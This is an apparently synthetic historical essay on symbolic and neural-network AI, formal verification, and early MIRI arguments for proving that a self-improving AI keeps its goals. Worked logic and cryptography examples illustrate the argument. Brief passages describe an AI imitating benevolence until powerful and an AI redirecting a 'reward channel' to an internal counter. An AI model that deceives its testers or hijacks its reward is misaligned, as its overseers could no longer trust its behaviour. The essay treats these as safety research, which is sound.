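# Symbolic AI, brain-like AI and the hope for provably friendly machines

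## Logic-based and brain-like AI before 2000

Symbolic AI and connectionist AI are the two oldest approaches to building intelligent machines. Symbolic AI applies hand-written rules of inference to explicit symbols. The philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI, in 1985. Connectionist AI uses networks of simple units and learns the strengths of the connections between them from data. Deep learning is its modern form. "Brain-like AI" is a looser term for any design modeled on the brain, so it covers connectionist networks and some much closer imitations of biology.

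From the 1950s onwards, researchers argued mainly about whether symbolic or brain-like AI would work, but after 2000 a small group began to argue about which would be safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others hoped to build what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a very capable AI whose goals are, and remain, good for humanity. They held that a machine able to rewrite its own code would be safe only if somebody proved the rewrites correct, and that nobody could do this for an opaque, brain-like system. Their argument relies on the older ideas that people can read a symbolic system but not a network, and that they can use mathematics to establish in advance how a program will behave. Both ideas are partly right, but by 1990 critics had already found many of the cases where they fail.

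The names of the two schools are a little misleading. Ashok Goel, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech and former editor of *AI Magazine*, points out that the symbolic school is really committed to knowledge and its use in reasoning, and the connectionist school to learning associations from data with little or no prior knowledge. Symbols and networks are the usual means to those ends. Goel also complains that each school tends to attack a caricature of the other, so it helps to start with an example small enough to show both in full.

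### One policy, written down and learned

Suppose a program guards a clinic's files using two rules. The first is that every file in the medical folder is private. The second is that the program refuses anyone who asks for a private file they don't own. The program also knows that a file called "scan" is in the medical folder and that Bob does not own it. Bob asks for "scan", and the program must decide whether to refuse him.

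A symbolic program can answer by resolution, the method that J. A. Robinson, in *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), designed for computers. Resolution works by refutation: assume the opposite of the thing to be shown, then look for a contradiction. The program first turns every rule into a clause, which is a list of alternatives at least one of which must hold. "If A then B" becomes "not A, or B". The example then has five clauses, the last of them being the assumption to refute:

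1. File *f* is not medical, or *f* is private.
2. File *f* is not private, or person *u* owns *f*, or the program refuses *u* the file *f*.
3. The scan is medical.
4. Bob does not own the scan.
5. The program does not refuse Bob the scan.

In every step, the program finds a statement in one clause and its negation in another, removes both, and joins whatever remains into a new clause. Clauses 5 and 2, with Bob for *u* and the scan for *f*, leave "the scan is not private, or Bob owns it". Combining that with clause 4 leaves "the scan is not private". Clause 1 turns this into "the scan is not medical", and clause 3 cancels that, leaving a clause with no alternatives. Such a clause cannot be true, so the assumption was false and the program refuses Bob. Finding substitutions that make two statements match is called unification, which MathWorld describes as a key technique in proofs of this kind.

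A simple network for the same job has one unit and two inputs. The input "medical" is 1 if the file is in the medical folder and 0 otherwise, and "owner" is 1 if the person asking owns the file and 0 otherwise. The unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results, and refuses the request if the total exceeds a threshold. Both weights and the threshold start at zero. The network is then trained on four requests labeled with the right answers. If it wrongly opens a file, it raises the weight of every input that was 1 and lowers the threshold. If it wrongly refuses, it does the reverse.

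| Request | Total and threshold | Network's answer | Right answer | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not medical, not owner | 0 and 0 | Open | Open | None |
| Medical, not owner | 0 and 0 | Open | Refuse | Medical weight to 1, threshold to −1 |
| Not medical, owner | 0 and −1 | Refuse | Open | Owner weight to −1, threshold to 0 |
| Medical, owner | 0 and 0 | Open | Open | None |

After two mistakes, the network gets all four requests right on a second pass. It now represents the policy entirely with a weight of 1, a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0.

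Both systems refuse Bob. A reader can see why by following the symbolic program's answer line by line, and can extend the policy to payroll files by adding one sentence. For the network, the reader has only three numbers to examine. They are easy to decode here, but no part of the network corresponds to the idea of privacy, which the symbolic rules use as a step between "medical" and "refuse".

The loss is plainer in a slightly larger network, with two hidden units between the inputs and the output. The first unit fires when 0.7 × medical + 0.9 × owner exceeds 0.5, and the second when 1.3 × owner − 0.2 × medical exceeds 0.6. The output refuses when 0.8 × first − 1.7 × second exceeds 0.3. This network also gives the right answer in all four cases. But its first hidden unit responds to "medical file or rightful owner", a category that nobody asked for and that has no name, and countless other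 settings of the six weights and three thresholds would work as well. An administrator can test all four possible requests, but a network with 300 yes-or-no inputs has more possible requests than there are atoms in the observable universe.

However, readable rules can still be wrong. The two rules above don't cover what happens if a nurse copies the scan to a folder outside the medical one, and even a careful reader might miss the omission.

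### Logic and the problem of common sense

The symbolic approach began with mathematics. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw created the Logic Theorist, a theorem prover (a program that searches for formal proofs), and Newell and Simon described it in a RAND Corporation report dated June 15, 1956. The program tried to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, it proved 38 of the first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof of theorem 2.85 than the book's. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* adds that the team wrote up its results with the program as a co-author and that the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* was evidently unwilling to publish a paper written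 partly by a machine.

The difficulty in proving theorems by machine is search, because a few axioms imply a great many statements, those imply many more, and almost all of them are useless for the theorem at hand. Newell and Simon's *The Logic Theory Machine* proposed using heuristics, rules of thumb like those people use to solve problems, instead of a systematic procedure. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang programmed systematic methods on an IBM 704 computer. According to Zhang (2023), in *A Historical Interaction Between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*, an improved version proved 200 theorems of *Principia* in propositional logic and 150 in first-order logic (the kind that can express "all" and "some"). On these theorems, the systematic method did better than heuristics.

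Systematic methods had their own problem, combinatorial explosion. Many of the provers before 1965 took general statements, substituted particular objects for the variables, and tested the results for a contradiction. Robinson identified the growth in the number of substitutions as the main obstacle. For example, a problem might have one named object, *a*, and one function, *g*, that combines two objects into a third. At the start there is one object to substitute. After one round of combination there are two, *a* and *g(a, a)*, and after further rounds there are 5, 26, 677 and then 458,330. With 677 objects, a single rule with three variables would have about 310 million instances. Resolution avoids most of this growth because it makes a substitution only when two clauses need it to cancel. Robinson proved that the method is complete, meaning that if a set of clauses contains a contradiction,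 repeated resolution will eventually find it. This may take a long time, however, and Robinson described the simplest procedure based on the method as quite inefficient.

Robinson also gave up the requirement that a person be able to see, in a single act of thought, that each inference is correct. Traditional systems kept their inferences small enough to meet this requirement, which people later took to be the great merit of logic. Resolution is machine-oriented, in Robinson's phrase, and its single steps are often too large for a person to grasp at once. A machine can still check every step. A resolution proof is therefore transparent in that nothing in it is hidden, but people may still not understand it.

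John McCarthy wanted to apply logic outside mathematics. In "Programs with Common Sense", a 1958 conference paper, he proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store facts about the world as sentences in logic and decide what to do by deduction. Users would improve it by telling it things, without changing its code. In the paper's example of a trip to the airport, the program would start with premises such as "I am at my desk" and "my desk is at home", along with general rules about walking and driving, and deduce that it should walk from the desk to the car.

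In *Discussion of the Paper*, the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said that McCarthy's paper belonged in a journal of half-baked ideas. Some of his complaints were about details, such as that if "at" means "near", then the desk is near the door, the door is near the street, and soon everything is near everything else. His main objection was more fundamental. He asked how a machine with millions of facts in memory would pick out the few that should serve as premises. When planning a trip to the airport, for example, it might need to consider that a taxi could be cheaper or that the flight might not be worth catching. McCarthy answered that the example was meant to show a kind of reasoning, not to be a practical travel plan, but he conceded that "the logic is intended to be faultless although its premises cannot be guaranteed."

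In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a more technical difficulty, the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules: after someone paints an object blue, it is blue, and after someone moves an object to a place, it is in that place. If someone paints a red object in the house blue and then moves it to the garden, we would conclude by common sense that there is now a blue object in the garden. But the two rules imply only that the object is in the garden, because they don't rule out that moving it changes its colour.

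The obvious repair is to add rules for what each action leaves unchanged, such as that moving an object does not change its colour. But most actions leave most things unchanged, so a world with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N such rules, or nearly a hundred thousand for a hundred actions and a thousand properties. It would be simpler to have one general rule that things stay as they are unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule, because it requires withdrawing a conclusion when contrary evidence appears, and in classical logic a new premise never cancels an old conclusion. Researchers spent much of the 1980s and early 1990s on logics that allow conclusions to be withdrawn, and the Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical problem as more or less solved.

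A philosophical version of the problem remains, and it closely resembles Bar-Hillel's question. A robot takes a cup from a cupboard and updates its record of where the cup is. If a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too. The robot cannot practically recheck all its records each time it moves an arm, so it must consider only what is relevant, and that depends on whether it is making tea or cleaning the cupboard. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress here, since a program could recognise one context only by placing it in a broader one, and he took this as a reason to give up the symbolic picture of the mind. Jerry Fodor still held that thinking is chiefly inference over sentence-like representations, but he saw the problem as an obstacle to a computational account of how people settle what to believe. Whether they were right is still disputed. In engineering practice,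 symbolic AI did succeed mostly in narrow domains, where a designer could list the relevant facts beforehand. Zhang gives the examples of DENDRAL, a program that worked out chemical structures from mass-spectrometer data, and MYCIN, a program for medical diagnosis that never went into use.

Douglas Lenat began the Cyc project in 1984 to address the shortage of common sense in AI. He aimed to write down, as logical sentences, the background knowledge that encyclopaedias leave out because every reader has it, such as the fact that people stop buying things when they die, or that a glass of water held upside down is soon empty. Inference programs would then reason over the whole collection. Lenat's team divided it into "microtheories", sets of statements that hold within some context, so that vampires could exist in the microtheory for horror novels but not in the one for biology. In a 1995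 article Lenat estimated that the project had so far taken a person-century of effort and produced roughly a million hand-written axioms. The results impressed few outsiders. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* repeats a verdict from 2001 that Cyc was "one of the most controversial endeavors of the artificial intelligence history". Cyc was the most determined test of the idea that a general, readable mind could be built, and by 2000 it had not produced one.

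### Networks from the perceptron to backpropagation

The network tradition also comes partly from logic. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts observed that a nerve cell either fires or does not, much as a statement is either true or false, and they built a formal model in which each neuron stands for a proposition. Unlike their neurons, Frank Rosenblatt's 1957 perceptron learned. It is the device in the file example, which has weighted inputs and a threshold, and training sets the weights. Rosenblatt first ran it as software on an IBM 704, the same model of computer that Wang used for theorem proving, and then built a machine, the Mark I Perceptron, which his team used to classify images. Zhang reports that Rosenblatt drew substantial public and private funding and openly said that the symbolic approach could never achieve true AI.

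Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert replied in 1969 with the book *Perceptrons*, which proved limits on what such devices can compute. The best-known limit concerns "exclusive or", or XOR. Suppose an alarm should sound when exactly one of two guards has turned a key. The keys have weights *a* and *b*, and the alarm sounds when the total weight of the turned keys exceeds a threshold *t*. With neither key turned the alarm must be silent, so *t* is at least 0. With one key turned it must sound, so *a* and *b* are each greater than *t*. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the alarm sound when both keys are turned.

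Zhang makes the common mistake of writing that Minsky and Papert extended this result to networks with several layers. A single hidden layer is enough for XOR. In 1969 the field lacked a good way to train hidden units, because the data include the right answer for the output but not for the units in between. Funding and interest still dwindled.

Backpropagation supplied the missing method for training hidden units. It replaces the hard threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The procedure runs an example forward through the network and measures the error *E* at the output. It then works backwards layer by layer, using the chain rule to find how fast *E* would change with each weight *w*, written ∂*E*/∂*w*. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error. The new *w* is the old *w* minus η × ∂*E*/∂*w*,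 where η sets the size of the step. The procedure thus adjusts the hidden units according to their contribution to the error, without anyone deciding what they should represent. This is convenient, but it is also why nobody knows what they represent after training.

Paul Werbos showed in his 1974 doctoral thesis that a network with an extra layer and backpropagation could solve XOR, but few people noticed. Interest in neural networks revived in the 1980s. The physicist John Hopfield drew other physicists into the field, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation famous. *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a collection led by Rumelhart and James McClelland, appeared the same year. Goel, then a doctoral student, remembers the excitement, along with claims that symbolic AI had failed and that networks could do everything it did,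 or soon would. But computers could not yet train large networks, and interest had faded again by the end of the century.

### Minsky against both sides

Minsky had helped found symbolic AI and had co-written the book that exposed the perceptron's limits, but by then he was unhappy with the state of both fields. In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, Minsky (1990) argued that asking which approach is best is the wrong question, because each fails where the other is strong. Networks were good at recognising patterns and coping with noise, but poor at anything that requires holding a partial result in memory while exploring an alternative, such as planning or parsing a sentence. Symbolic programs could plan and parse well, but failed on inputs that only nearly matched their rules. Minsky wanted large systems made of many specialised parts, some symbolic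 and some connectionist, with other parts to manage them.

The criticism of symbolic AI bears directly on the later hope for provably safe machines. Minsky blamed its rigidity on an "excessive concern with logical consistency and provability". He allowed that this concern might eventually be proper, but thought the subject was too immature for it. In mathematics "for all X, P(X)" can be strictly true, because mathematicians define the worlds they reason about. Minsky thought that in the real world the same formula was shorthand for the much weaker claim that P(X) is likely to be useful for certain goals in the present context, given suitable methods of inference. There is little point in demanding perfect inference from assumptions that nobody can guarantee. McCarthy had conceded the premise of this argument in 1958, but evidently thought it less damaging.

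Readable rules also became less of an advantage as they multiplied. When a rule-based program fails, the programmer adds a rule. This works well at first, but each new rule is more likely than the last to interact with existing ones in unexpected ways. As a result, a person can understand any line of the program and still be unable to predict what the whole program will do.

Minsky called opacity the most serious limitation of neural networks. Other systems cannot access the knowledge in a network's numerical weights, so they cannot reason about it or correct it piece by piece. Minsky thought logic could obscure meaning too. In the standard notation of propositional logic, the simple thought "At least two of these four statements are true" becomes a list of six pairs in which it is hard to recognize. He also thought opacity was sometimes unavoidable, since the human brain seems to be full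 of parts that use one another without access to how the others work. He proposed supervision as a remedy, with "watchers to watch each watcher" so that no part of the system got too much control over the rest.

Minsky expected uniform networks to stop improving past a certain size unless something forced them to organise their knowledge into clear parts, though he added that this limit might lie beyond any size that mattered in practice. Deep learning later advanced a great deal without any such provision, so this prediction has aged badly, but the complaint about opacity has held up better.

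### I. J. Good and three meanings of "brain-like"

I. J. Good did not have a logical machine in mind when he wrote the founding text on self-improving machines, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing during the war, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

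Good had several reasons to expect this machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons, all working in parallel. Computers might become a million times faster than neurons, but Good thought this speed would probably not make up for doing one thing at a time. He expected the network to handle most questions of meaning by itself, provided that its builders chose the parameters well, and to learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He also suspected that natural language, more than formal logic, is an essential ingredient of scientific imagination. An ordinary computer might work alongside the network, performing the operations that are easier to formalise.

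Good's paper contains all three things that people have since called brain-like AI, which differ in how closely they imitate the brain. The loosest imitation is the artificial neural network, which borrows little from biology beyond the idea of many simple units with adjustable connections. Backpropagation, for example, did not come from observing the brain. A closer imitation copies particular mechanisms that neuroscientists have found or proposed. Good spent much of the paper on one of these, a modification of the psychologist Donald Hebb's theory that groups of neurons active together form "cell assemblies" and that these assemblies carry thoughts. The closest is whole brain emulation, a detailed copy of a particular brain running on a computer. Good touched on the general idea when he remarked that one might simulate every neuron in a brain for a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars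 per artificial neuron.

The distinction matters for safety because the three would be opaque in different ways, and people would have different reasons to trust or distrust each. An emulation of a kind and sensible person might have that person's values even if nobody understood how the brain stores them. A neural network trained on data is not copied from a person whose values it could inherit. An argument against one may not apply to the others, and writers on both sides of the later debate have not always said which they meant.

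### What a proof about a program proves

The derivation about Bob settled one request, but a proof about a program covers every request anyone could make. The field that produces such proofs is called formal verification. It requires a specification, which is a formal statement of what the system must or must not do. For the clinic, the specification could be that for every person *u* and every file *f*, if *f* is medical and *u* does not own it, the program never opens *f* for *u*. A person or a theorem prover must then find a proof that the program meets the specification. Finally, a small program called a proof checker confirms that each step of the proof follows from the rules of logic.

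To prove the clinic's program correct, suppose that it opens a file only after a resolution search has ended without finding a refusal. Take any *u* and *f* that fit the specification. By the first rule *f* is private, so by the second a refusal follows. Since resolution is complete, the search cannot end without finding that refusal, and the file stays shut. The proof holds for every such *u* and *f*, not just for Bob and the scan. It would fail at the last step if the programmer had added a time limit and had the program open the file whenever time ran out. Trying to write the proof would probably expose that mistake, and finding such errors is a large part of what verification is good for.

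Finding a proof is very different from checking one. The search can be long and can use any method, including human inspiration or luck, without affecting the check. If the checker is sound, a bad prover can waste time but cannot get a false proof accepted. Designers therefore keep checkers small. Robin Milner's LCF system set the pattern in the 1970s by allowing only a small core of code to create theorems, so that errors elsewhere in a large program could not produce a false one.

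The one-unit network also satisfies this specification, and one line of arithmetic proves it, since a medical file and a person who is not the owner give a total of 1, which exceeds 0. Mathematics applies to learned weights as it does to any other numbers. Proving the same for a large network is harder, both because of its size and because the specification refers to medical files. Here someone had supplied an input called "medical". If the network saw only the pixels of a scanned page, there would be no formal definition of "medical" to use in a proof.

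Verification worked best on computer chips. A chip's design cannot change after manufacture, mistakes are expensive, and arithmetic has an agreed mathematical standard for correct answers. In 1994 a mathematician, Thomas Nicely, found that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly, because several entries were missing from a table inside it. Intel took a charge of $475 million. Its rival AMD was then preparing its K5 processor, and J Strother Moore, Tom Lynch and Matt Kaufmann used a theorem prover to show that the K5's division program gave correctly rounded results for every permitted pair of numbers, which were too many to test individually.

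Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made an early case against program verification in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" (1979). They argued that mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues have read the proof, lectured on it, simplified it and used it in other work, not because someone has written out a formal derivation. False theorems rarely survive this process. In their view, proofs about programs will never go through it, because such proofs are long and dull, and nobody reads them for pleasure or builds on them. They added that the specification of a real system can be as long and messy as the system itself, and may well contain mistakes of its own.

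Proof checkers answer much of this objection. A small program is good at the tedious reading that no colleague would do, and once a sound checker has accepted a proof, other people hardly need to review it. But the checker only confirms that the program being verified meets its formal specification. People still have to judge whether the specification describes something they should want.

James Fetzer raised a philosophical objection in "Program Verification: The Very Idea" (1988). It angered verification researchers, ten of whom signed a letter attacking the journal that printed it. Fetzer distinguished a program as an abstract mathematical object from a program as a cause of events in a physical machine. Logic can prove things about the first. The behavior of the second depends on wires, voltages and temperature, which we can learn about only by observation, and observation never gives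 certainty. A proof therefore concerns a model of the machine, and whether the machine matches the model is an empirical question. Avra Cohn, a verification researcher who had worked on proofs for a British military microprocessor called Viper, argued similarly in 1989 that one cannot prove a theorem about a physical device or a designer's intention.

Fetzer was right about the logic, but engineers mostly carried on as before because they had never needed certainty. A proof that removes every design error from a divider is worth having even if the chip may still overheat. The remaining gap between the model and the real system matters less when people understand the system well. Transistors are well understood and the rules of arithmetic are not in doubt. At the clinic the gap is already wider, because the proof assumes that staff put medical files in the right folder and that the person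 logged in as the owner is the owner.

Everyone in this argument also assumed that the program that ran would be the one that had been proved correct. That assumption would fail for Good's ultraintelligent machine, because the machine would design its own replacement.

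## The case for proving a self-improving AI correct, 2001 to 2013

An AI that improves itself would need a new proof for every new version. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, came to think that such proofs were the only way to keep an AI's goals fixed while everything else about it changed. They never laid out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together from their papers, interviews and mailing-list messages, it goes roughly like this:

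1. An AI that is good at AI research may rewrite itself a very large number of times.
2. If one of those rewrites damages its goals, the damage may be permanent.
3. Testing can't make the risk per rewrite small enough, because it covers only the cases that somebody tries.
4. Formal proof can, because a long proof that a machine has checked is as reliable as a short one.

The conclusion is that the AI should adopt a rewrite only when it has a proof that the rewrite leaves its goals intact.

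The first premise comes from Good's intelligence explosion, and later writers added numbers to it. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that an AI might need to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophe. In Muehlhauser's (2013) interview, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Fallenstein, a Bristol University researcher who had attended MIRI's workshops, spoke of billions of rewrites. Neither number came from a model of how an AI would improve, so both are best read as illustrations.

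The second premise needs some defense, because an AI with good goals has a reason to keep them. People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible, since a powerful AI could edit its own code and remove any constraint. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that being able to change one's motives is different from wanting to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently doesn't want people to die. But a rewrite could still damage the AI's goals by accident, and the new version would then have the same reason to protect its bad goals.

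Even an ordinary chip has far too many possible states to test them all, according to IMA's *Predicting Performance*. Fallenstein thought testing a self-improving AI was a different and worse problem. The designers want to know whether a change a young AI makes today will still have good results once the AI is superintelligent and has spread through the solar system, and nobody can simulate that without already having the resources of a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and colleagues added that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, in which case its builders would learn very little from good test results.

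### From recovering from errors to ruling them out

In an online discussion in September 2000, before he began asking for proofs, Yudkowsky (2000) wrote that zero errors was an improbable goal, but that zero *nonrecoverable* errors should be achievable if the designers built an AI they could trust to recover from their mistakes.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, developed this idea at nearly book length. He ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false, and he advised designers to assume that nobody could restrain it by force. His safeguards included layered mistake detection and a hardware "flight recorder". He mentioned zero risk only in a passage about ideal software, alongside other unrealistic features such as a telepathic user interface. Much of the protection was supposed to come from the AI understanding what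 its programmers meant, so that ideally it would do the right thing even if all of them had described it wrongly.

In a 2008 essay, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky dated his change of mind to late 2002. He had looked back at the AI designs he proposed in 1997 and realized that, so far as they were coherent at all, they would have killed everyone. He had also had careful arguments at the time for tolerating the risk. He concluded that the only rule that would have saved him was to refuse to proceed until he positively knew it was safe. This rule required anyone who wanted to build an AI to show first that it was safe, but it did not yet define what would count as knowing.

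By 2004 Yudkowsky had a plan for proving a self-improving AI correct. Metaqualia (2004), a pseudonymous member of the SL4 mailing list, reposted a chat in which he described it. The designers would start with an invariant, a property that stays true through every change to a system. They would then build a process that obeys the invariant as a matter of deduction, not probability, and that builds only successors that provably obey it too.

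Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, divided the work into four problems. Developers had to define a class of invariants that a self-improving system could provably keep, design a system that proves it keeps one of them, and find a reliable method for turning a human intention into an invariant. They also had to intend something good. He wanted near-certainty about the hardware, but suggested a confidence of, say, 90% for the step from intention to invariant.

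### The arithmetic of repeated rewrites

If every rewrite has the same chance *p* of ruining the AI's goals, the rewrites fail independently, and nobody can repair the damage, then the chance that the goals survive *n* rewrites is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For small *p*, this is very close to *e*^(−*pn*).

| Number of rewrites | Chance of ruin per rewrite | Chance that the goals survive |
|---|---|---|
| One thousand | One in a million | 99.9% |
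| One million | One in a million | 37% |
| One billion | One in a million | Practically zero |
| One billion | One in 100 billion | 99% |

The last row comes from setting *e*^(−*pn*) equal to 0.99. Then *pn* is about 0.01, so with a billion rewrites *p* must be about 10⁻¹¹, the figure Fallenstein gave Muehlhauser.

No realistic testing could show that *p* is that small. To be 95% confident that *p* is below one in 100 billion, a tester would need about 300 billion independent trials without a failure, and each trial would have to follow a rewritten AI into the distant future.

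The formula simplifies the problem a little by treating the risks as equal and independent. If they are unequal, the overall risk depends roughly on their sum. For example, if the first rewrite carries a risk of half a percent and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 1%, and the AI can go on rewriting itself forever with a 99% chance of keeping its goals. The failures may also be linked. If a single hidden flaw would ruin either every rewrite or none, a million rewrites carry the same risk as one.

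Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, had both kinds of flexibility in mind when he said that he would try a martingale before mathematical logic. He described a martingale as a statistical process whose failures are correlated with each other, so that the total risk can stay bounded over very long periods even with some randomness at every step. Muehlhauser put this to Fallenstein, who accepted it as a more flexible version of the same calculation but did not think it removed the need for extreme confidence at most steps. Fallenstein was right if a step's risk means its risk given that everything has gone well so far. A billion such risks that add up to 1% must average one in 100 billion. The arithmetic doesn't show what could make the risks that small.

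### Why a long proof can be as reliable as a short one

Proof entered the argument because of an unusual property that Yudkowsky described on a mailing list in September 2005. He argued that if the axioms are consistent, a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because "There are no independent sources of failure." He did not think this made proofs certain, since the axioms might be inconsistent.

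In informal reasoning, the risk of error grows with the length of the argument. Suppose each step has an independent one in a thousand chance of containing an error that a careful reader misses. An argument of ten steps is then sound with a probability of 99%, but for ten thousand steps the probability is about one in 22,000. A formal proof replaces these many small independent risks with a few shared ones, because a proof checker applies the same few rules to every step. If the rules are sound and the checker works, all ten thousand steps are valid.

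The 2006 chapter, published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008, uses chips to show that proving a design correct was already normal engineering. Theorem provers of the time could not prove a chip with 155 million transistors correct by themselves because of combinatorial explosion. Human mathematicians can find much harder proofs, but they make mistakes. Engineers therefore had a person choose each lemma (an intermediate result), a complicated program find a formal proof of it, and a simple program check the steps. Yudkowsky suggested that a true AI could both invent large designs as a person does and verify them as a machine does. He called this one way an AI might remain knowably stable through many rewrites, but he did not explore it in detail.

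The analogy has a gap, however, because his remark about ten thousand steps concerns a single proof, while the argument requires a million successive proofs to be as reliable as one. They would be if they all used the same axioms, specification and checker. Chip designers can easily arrange that because the checker isn't part of the chip. But an AI that improves all of itself would sooner or later try to improve its checker, and would have to decide whether to trust the new one. Löb's theorem, a result about what formal systems can prove about their own reliability, makes that decision much harder than it looks.

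Hardware also brings back some of the independent risk, because a cosmic ray might flip a bit in the middle of a check during any of the billion rewrites. Fallenstein therefore proposed to prove theorems about an ideal computer and to handle the real one with probability and error correction. This part of the plan is fairly convincing. If a checker errs once in a million checks, three independent copies that take a majority vote will err about three times in a trillion. Engineers know how to do this for bit flips, but they have no similar method for mistakes about what the AI should want.

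### Three things that "provably friendly" could mean

Critics often accused Yudkowsky of wanting a "provably friendly" AI. The phrase could refer to at least three different claims, and a version of each can be made about the program that guards the clinic's files.

One claim is about internal structure. For the clinic, the claim would be that the code never opens a medical file for someone it has recorded as not being the owner. For an AI, the claim would be that the code, including any code it writes for its successors, keeps pursuing its specified goal. Yudkowsky and colleagues used the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Nobody could tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but they might be able to tell that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped for strong guarantees of this sort because programs run on chips,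 which are almost perfectly deterministic.

A much stronger claim about behavior in the world would be that no stranger will ever read Bob's scan. No proof about the program can establish this, because a stranger could read the scan over Bob's shoulder. Yudkowsky had accepted this limit by May 2004. In the chat that Metaqualia reposted, he said that mathematical proof can maintain an invariant only over things the AI controls almost deterministically, such as its own transistors.

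The remaining claim is that the goals are good. The clinic's rules might be bad for patients even if the program follows them perfectly, for example by keeping an unconscious patient's records from an emergency doctor. For AI, Yudkowsky's example was a goal of producing smiling humans. While the AI is young and weak, it does ordinary things that make people happy. Once it is powerful enough, it finds that a tiny picture of a smiley face satisfies the same formal description, and it fills the universe with those. In *Technical definitions of FAI*, Yudkowsky made the same point about AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. An AI of that type might provably keep maximizing its "reward channel" but come to apply the term to a counter inside itself instead of the button its designers had in mind, in which case the proof would be valid but wouldn't make anyone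 safer.

Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, tried to clear up the confusion in October 2013 with *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He wrote that the staff tried to avoid phrases like "provably Friendly" and that he had found no case of Yudkowsky using that one. If Yudkowsky had used it, Muehlhauser wrote, he had probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure that would increase people's confidence in its friendliness, not proofs about its behavior in the physical world.

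The critics did have some basis for the phrase. A year later Muehlhauser added passages that a reader had sent in. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of a "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining what he meant. That December he wrote that programmers with strong insight should directly create a mind whose changes to itself were "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic", and that he saw no other way to hit a small enough target. A reader could easily take this as a promise about outcomes. MIRI's formal work encouraged that reading, because it often used a toy AI that acts only after proving that the action leads to a good outcome. Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that no realistic AI would literally do this.

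Michael Wilson, another participant on the SL4 list who worked on designs of this kind, distinguished more clearly than most between "Friendliness structure", which keeps an AI's goals within certain bounds, and "Friendliness content", which is what the goals should be (Wilson 2005). He thought Yudkowsky's work on structure was valid and important, but he was quite skeptical of Yudkowsky's ideas about content. He also stressed that the structural proof had to show only that the things the AI was optimizing for would stay within a certain region, however surprising its thoughts and actions might be.

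### Provable security as a precedent

Muehlhauser compared friendliness proofs with "provable security" in cryptography, where researchers had already spent decades learning how a system can be insecure despite a correct proof. Provable security goes back to an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979.

In Rabin's scheme, the user publishes a large number *N*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message, the sender turns it into a number, squares it, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *N*. Decrypting it means finding a square root of that remainder, which is easy for anyone who knows the two primes. Rabin proved that any efficient way to do it without them would also give an efficient way to factor *N*. This theorem makes the scheme secure only if factoring is hard, which nearly everyone assumes is true for ordinary computers but nobody had proved.

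Ron Rivest soon noticed a different problem. The attacker might trick the user into decrypting something. Take *N* = 77 = 7 × 11. The attacker picks 9, squares it to get 81, and divides by 77, which leaves 4. The attacker then persuades the user to decrypt 4. In this arithmetic 4 has four square roots: 2, 9, 68 and 75. If the user's software returns 2, the attacker subtracts it from 9 and gets 7, one of the secret primes. If it returns 75, the difference is 66, whose largest common factor with 77 is 11, the other prime. If it returns 9 or 68, the attacker learns nothing but can try again. Embarrassingly, Rabin's proof relies on the same calculation. He had shown that anyone who can take square roots can factor *N*, and Rivest's attacker gets the user to take them.

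Other attacks bypassed the mathematics. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher broke an early version of the RSA system by studying the error messages it returned after failed attacks. Attackers have also sometimes recovered secrets by measuring the power a computer uses or the radiation it gives off while encrypting. Security proofs usually leave out these "side channels".

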